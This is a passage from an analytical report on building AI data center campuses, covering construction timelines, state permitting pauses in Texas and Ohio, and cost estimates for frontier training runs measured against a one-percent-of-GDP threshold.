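Some of the forecasts behind that range can now be checked. Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus to reach one gigawatt of facility power in January 2026, and the campus had reached it by March. Colossus 2 was meant to take 12 months and took no more than 16. Stargate Abilene was due in July. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, about 0.87 gigawatts of facility power. According to Kern, Epoch estimates that the last two opened around November 1. That would make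 Abilene three or four months late, although Oracle hasn't confirmed the date.

A seven-gigawatt site need not take seven times as long to build as a one-gigawatt site. Builders clear the land, lay the roads and connect the main substation mostly at the start, and can then work on several buildings at once. If each building takes 18 months and builders start a new one every three months, the first opens after 18 months and another opens every three months after that, with six under construction at any time. With buildings the size of those in Ohio, the campus would grow by about 1.9 gigawatts a year.

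years to build = years to the first gigawatt + remaining gigawatts ÷ gigawatts added per year

The table applies this to a 7-gigawatt site. The slower rate is the one Microsoft plans for its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, and the faster one is what Fairwater would need to reach 6.4 gigawatts by mid-2030.

| Growth after the first gigawatt | First gigawatt in 1 year | In 2 years | In 3.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
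| 1.2 GW a year | 6.0 years | 7.0 years | 8.6 years |
| 2.1 GW a year | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | 6.5 years |

Because Epoch's first gigawatt is facility power, each result should be up to three months longer. A builder that takes two years to build the first gigawatt would finish in five to seven years, or in fourteen if it built one gigawatt at a time. The growth rate matters more than a fast start, and it depends on how many crews can work at once and how soon the power arrives.

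Delays are common even without a shortage or a political dispute. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that slow construction will push nearly a third of the US capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

### The Texas pause and the new governors

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection through ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) explains that the order halted approvals, including the study meant to clear the first batch of large projects. ERCOT had requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of them from data centers. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits.

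The environmental regulator resumed its reviews on November 16, and one of its first permits went to SpaceX's Starbase project. Grid approvals were still on hold at the start of December. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by December 10 and present its findings on December 17, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). About 95 percent of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 had indicated they were open to publishing their answers.

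The next pause could be broader. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, takes office on January 19 and has promised a moratorium on all data center approvals until the legislature passes new protections. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) quotes John Hall, who heads an environmental research center in the state, saying that extending the moratorium is largely within her authority. Passing those protections will be harder because Republicans still control the state senate.

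Abbott's grid pause exempted projects already approved and under construction, sites that generate all their own power, and the parts of Texas outside ERCOT (Houston Public Media, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*, 2026). Fermi America's proposed 11-gigawatt site in Amarillo may have been exempt, since its developers plan to generate their own power and parts of the Panhandle are outside ERCOT. But gas plants need state air permits, so a moratorium on all approvals would probably cover it.

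Rystad Energy expects a renewed Texas pause to delay about 3 gigawatts if it lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027, and more than 10 gigawatts if pauses continue for another year. Both amounts are small compared with the 121 gigawatts it expects nationwide from 2027 to 2030. But a single huge site that still needed a permit when the pause began would be delayed for the whole pause.

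Ohio matters more to the forecast because PORTS-Pike is there. Its governor-elect, Amy Acton, supports a "conditional moratorium" until data centers use union labor, pay all their utility costs and bring their own energy, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). PORTS-Pike already plans its own generation, so it could probably meet her terms. But Acton hasn't said whether she would act by executive order, and Republicans kept both chambers of the legislature. A pause on new construction would mainly threaten the later buildings, which the campus needs to reach the threshold.

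Thomas counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. These states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41 percent of the US total. The 56.7 gigawatts under construction nationwide are less exposed because the pledges target new projects. Pennsylvania, where developers have proposed a 4.5-gigawatt campus at Homer City, has set conditions instead of a pause. An August 18 order requires local approval before the state issues its permits, and developers must pay for their own energy infrastructure, according to McGuireWoods (2026).

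Opposition to data centers crosses party lines. In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten Americans opposed building them in their communities. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* reports that 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban. A rural site has fewer neighbors, but it still needs agreement from a county government whose voters may also object.

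Federal law could help with only some of these delays. A bipartisan bill, the American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026, would make federal permits for power plants and transmission lines easier to get, according to *China, America's Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers*, a post by the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group critical of the moratoria. The bill would also stop utilities from charging households for the extra plants and lines that large data centers need. But the pauses in Texas and elsewhere concern state permits and grid approvals. Members of both chambers of Congress have also introduced bills for a national moratorium.

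Rules on who pays may last longer than the pauses. Customers signing new contracts in Virginia from January will have to commit for 14 years and provide up to $1.5 million in security per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy. At the full rate, the customer for an 8.4-gigawatt site would have to provide $12.6 billion, about 4 percent of the site's capital cost. Amazon or Microsoft could do that far more easily than a developer still looking for a tenant.

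### Why build everything in one place?

Training is the strongest technical reason to keep the chips on one campus. Chips training one model work on different pieces of data and must frequently combine the corrections they calculate for the model's internal numbers. Short cables within a campus carry this traffic quickly and cheaply.

Developers can also train a model across distant campuses. Each campus keeps a full copy of the model, works on its own data and sends only its combined corrections to the others. If the model has 2 trillion internal numbers and each correction takes two bytes, one exchange is 4 terabytes, or 32 terabits, which a 50-terabit-per-second link carries in about 0.6 seconds. A distance of 1,000 km adds about 0.005 seconds. If the campuses exchange corrections every 20 seconds, the transfer takes about 3 percent of their time, and they lose less if they keep calculating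 while the data moves. They can also exchange corrections less often, at some risk to the quality of the model. Google trained Gemini Ultra, which it announced in 2023, across several data centers. Campuses don't need to exchange corrections to answer users' requests, because each can handle its own.

A shared power plant also saves money. Suppose each turbine produces 0.4 gigawatts. A single site needing 8.4 gigawatts would run 21 turbines and might keep two spares, for a total of 23. Seven sites needing 1.2 gigawatts each would need 28, because each site would run three turbines and keep one spare. The five extra turbines add 2 gigawatts of capacity, which would cost about $7 billion at the Ohio price. On the estimate above, delaying the whole project by about two months would cost the same amount.

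Splitting the project could easily save more than two months. Seven one-gigawatt sites started together would all be finished in about two years if each took as long as a typical first gigawatt. Each could use its local grid's spare capacity, and on-site gas plants could be built at a scale contractors know. The builder would need seven sets of permits instead of one, but would lose only a seventh of the capacity if one site were refused. Splitting also spreads lenders' risk, as with Anthropic's five financed sites.

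Splitting a cluster among several sites helps most when the obstacle is local, and much less when the shortage is national or worldwide. Seven sites need as many transformers, chips and electricians as one large campus, and slightly more turbines, so a company that tried to build them all in two years might end up waiting for suppliers instead of for the grid.

Building a single large site abroad would avoid some American obstacles but create new ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, partly because Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects. Those estimates exclude the effects of the recent war between the United States and Iran. Iran's military has threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the Emirates. The study's war scenarios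 add six months to a year of delay and annual insurance costs of 0.5 to 1 percent of capital cost. For a $250 billion campus in Abu Dhabi, that insurance would cost $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion a year, and one attack could still disable much of a company's computing capacity.

OpenAI could spend more than one percent of US GDP without any single cluster costing that much. Its existing and planned commitments of about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems through 2030 would cost roughly $600 billion at the central estimate, or 1.9 percent of GDP. The largest single part, the first 4.25 gigawatts at PORTS-Pike in Ohio, would cost about $212 billion, two-thirds of the $322 billion threshold. If turbines or permits delayed the later buildings there, OpenAI could rent the remaining 3.75 gigawatts at four or five smaller sites. PORTS-Pike would then stay below the threshold even as OpenAI's total spending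 kept growing.

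## Would such a cluster mean a training run costing one percent of GDP?

No, a training run would cost far less, because it takes up only a few months of a cluster's working life. A developer that used an entire 7-gigawatt cluster for 100 days would spend about $16 billion to $21 billion on the run, or 0.05 to 0.07 percent of US GDP. An actual run would probably cost even less, because developers use only a small part of their computing for the final run that produces a finished model.

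### From purchase price to yearly cost

A capital recovery factor converts a purchase price into a yearly cost. It is the fraction of the price that an owner must earn each year to recover the money, with a return, over the equipment's working life:

capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the working life in years. At 6 percent over five years, the factor is 0.24, so equipment that costs $100 has to earn about $24 a year.

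In its model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI converts upfront costs to yearly ones by multiplying the cost of servers and networking by 0.24 and the cost of the facility, which lasts longer, by 0.13. The model assumes that the computers draw 71 percent of their rated power on average, that cooling and losses add 14 percent, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table uses these figures to split the total of $8.5 billion a year, and the last item is what remains.

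| | Capital cost ($bn) | Factor | Yearly cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 26 | 0.24 | 6.2 |
| Building, land and utility connections | 12 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| Electricity | – | – | 0.6 |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and water | – | – | 0.1 |
| Total | 38 | – | 8.5 |

The annual cost depends most on how long the computers last. Epoch's total rises to about $13 billion a year if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Electricity is only 7 percent of the total, so an idle cluster costs almost as much as a busy one. An owner who finishes a training run therefore has a strong reason to put the computers to other work immediately.

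Epoch's model assumes the cheaper GB200 racks. The central estimate is $50 billion per gigawatt, including $35 billion for hardware. At that estimate, the same factors give about $11 billion a year.

### A 100-day run on seven gigawatts

cost of a run = yearly cost of the cluster × share of the cluster used × days ÷ 365

The table assumes that the run uses the whole cluster.

| Assumption | Yearly cost per GW ($bn) | Yearly cost of 7 GW ($bn) | 100-day run ($bn) | Share of GDP |
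|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's model, computers last 7 years | 7 | 49 | 13 | 0.04% |
| Epoch's model | 8.5 | 60 | 16 | 0.05% |
| Central estimate of capital cost | 11 | 77 | 21 | 0.07% |
| Epoch's model, computers last 3 years | 13 | 91 | 25 | 0.08% |

A developer that rents its machines would pay about the amount in the last row. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. That is roughly $13 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt, including the cloud providers' profit.

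A run on brand-new chips could also cost more than the central estimate, because chips lose value fastest at the start. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts the value its hardware loses during a run as part of that run's cost. If a chip's value falls in line with the recent 45 percent yearly improvement in price-performance, it loses about 10 percent in its first 100 days. That is $24 billion on $245 billion of hardware. Buildings and running costs bring the total to $29 billion, or 0.09 percent of GDP.

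Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, cost $800 million to buy, while the training run itself cost $40 million. That ratio of 20 to 1 is close to the 17 to 1 in the central estimate for seven gigawatts.

### What a one-percent run would require

gigawatts = $322 billion × 365 ÷ (days × yearly cost per gigawatt)

At $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year, a 100-day run would need 138 gigawatts of IT power to cost $322 billion. This is more than 130 times the size of the largest cluster now running. Buying that much capacity would cost $5.3 trillion, or about 16 percent of GDP. A run lasting a full year would need 38 gigawatts, which would cost $1.4 trillion to buy, or 4.5 percent of GDP.

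At $11 billion per gigawatt a year, the required capacity falls to about 107 gigawatts for the 100-day run and 29 for the year-long one. The purchase prices hardly change, because more expensive hardware raises capital and yearly costs together.

With cooling, a cluster with 138 gigawatts of IT power would need about 165 gigawatts, a third of average US electricity generation. No single site could supply that, but a training run can span several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run that uses spare capacity at 23 gas plants, linked by 4,800 km of fiber. At the same average power per site, 138 gigawatts would take more than 300 sites.

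Money would also run short. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, so $5.3 trillion is more than five years of spending at that rate. The cost of the largest cluster would take a little over three years to go from $322 billion to $5.3 trillion if it kept growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, and more than five years if it doubled every 16 months. But Epoch AI argues that such growth cannot continue for long after 2027 unless AI greatly speeds up the economy, because annual investment, already very large, would have to more than double each year.

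### How developers divide their computing

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, so they include projections. They presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

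Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, failed attempts and unreleased models. The largest final run was GPT-4.5's, which Epoch estimates used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. OpenAI probably had around 200,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, so this run seems to have used only about a third of its chips.

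Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released.

| Developer | Research computing ($m) | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% |
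| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 216 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 141 | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu point out that experiments often leave chips idle, so final runs account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending. This difference matters little here because an idle chip costs its owner nearly as much as a working one.

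These shares are lower than earlier evidence suggested. Cottier and colleagues, drawing mainly on models from 2020 to 2022, assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run. The newer figures imply 4 to 10 times as much spending, though they cover a company's entire research program rather than the work behind one model.

Serving users has since taken a larger share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving more to research in 2024. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a roughly even split. Developers can often get the same performance by training a model longer or by letting it compute longer on each answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* calculates that, when they can, they should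 use comparable amounts of computing for training and inference.

If half of a cluster's computing went to research and 10 to 23 percent of that half went to final training runs, those runs would use 5 to 11 percent of the total. For a 7-gigawatt cluster costing $60 billion to $77 billion a year, their share would be $3 billion to $9 billion, or 0.01 to 0.03 percent of GDP. That covers all the final runs in a year, so a single run would cost less.

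A developer with several clusters could reserve the largest for training and serve users from the others, which would bring the cost of a run closer to $16–21 billion. Training would still have to share the machines with experiments. A run that used a third of the cluster for 100 days would cost $5–7 billion. GPT-4.5 seems to have used a third of OpenAI's chips.

Larger research budgets don't necessarily go into larger final runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch expected the next flagship model to reverse that decline.

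### Charging the whole cluster to one model

Some analysts think a model's cost should include the full price of the machines used to train it. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, one of the *Situational Awareness* essays, Aschenbrenner calls it "a mistake" to count only the rental cost of a run, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months.

*Report on frontier model training* compares long-term hardware rental to a mortgage. Developers get low rental prices by committing for several years, which is most of the hardware's useful life, so they pay for nearly all the value the machines will ever have. On this view, a model's cost is the full price of the hardware plus salaries, electricity and other expenses during the model's development. For GPT-4, that comes to about $500 million, compared with about $60 million for renting the hardware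 during the final run.

The two readings differ mainly in what they assume the machines are worth once the run is over:

cost of a run = purchase price − value of the cluster after the run + running costs

A training run on a 7-gigawatt cluster bought for $350 billion would cost more than one percent of GDP if the cluster were worthless afterward. If the buildings kept their value but the chips lost half of theirs, the run would cost about $125 billion, or 0.4 percent of GDP. If chip values followed the recent trend in price-performance, it would cost the $29 billion calculated above.

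Charging the cluster's full price to one model is fair when the builder has no other use for the machines and could not sell them for much. A start-up that raised money for a single attempt might be in that position, especially if it failed during a glut of chips. The full price is also the right figure for judging who can afford to compete and how much they could lose, as Cottier and colleagues note.

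A government crash program could be another such case. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, imagine the United States spending 0.8 percent of GDP a year for three years and using the computing power it buys for a 100-day run. The government would spend about $730 billion, or 2.3 percent of today's GDP, for a run that would cost about $45 billion if charged only for the time it used the computers. They estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, assuming the chips draw an average of 40 percent of their rated power. At full load, it would need about 18 gigawatts.

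The reading is much less fair for a commercial cluster. If a company trained two models a year for five years on a $322 billion cluster, charging the full price to each model would give a total of $3.2 trillion, ten times what the cluster cost. Aschenbrenner also counts the whole cluster because developers need it for experiments, failed runs and other models. This is a good reason to count the full price as a cost of competing at the frontier, but it undermines the case for charging it to one model. PORTS-Pike fits the commercial case, since OpenAI has leased it for 20 years and will be using the first buildings long before the last one opens.

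### What the cluster would show about Cotra's cap

Cotra's cap of one percent of GDP applies to the final training run, but later discussions are sometimes unclear about this. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, for example, describes willingness to spend as the money companies will put into "chips and data centers". By that definition, spending on a threshold cluster would seem to reach the cap. But under Cotra's definition, a 100-day run on an entire 7-gigawatt cluster would cost only 1/20 to 1/15 of the cap.

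According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra allowed for a program that spends up to one percent of GDP a year for up to five years. Its spending could total 5 percent of GDP, slightly more than the 4.5 percent needed to buy the machines for a year-long training run costing one percent of GDP. A 100-day run on the machines this program could buy would cost only about 0.3 percent of GDP.

A threshold cluster would be more informative about the earlier part of Cotra's forecast. Her path starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, which puts a run at about $8 billion in 2031 and $11 billion in 2032, in 2020 dollars. A run on the whole cluster would cost somewhat more than that, and a run using a third of it would cost less. A cluster that passed the threshold in those years would therefore fit her forecast quite well, but it wouldn't show whether spending could eventually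 reach the cap.

Such a cluster would be stronger evidence against a very early date for a training run costing one percent of GDP. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) applied Cotra's cap of one percent of GDP to the cost of a final run, which came to $233 billion using 2021 GDP. Extending the trend put a run at that cost in 2032. Allowing for slower growth moved the best guess to 2040, with a 90 percent interval of 2033 to 2062. Even at $233 billion, a 100-day run would need about 100 gigawatts, while the largest campus with a tenant for its full size should have about 8 gigawatts in 2032.

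A company could also build a threshold cluster without believing any single model was worth one percent of GDP, because it would expect years of revenue from customers. To test the cap, a developer would have to give up most of that revenue for a year and train one model on the equivalent of four or five such clusters.
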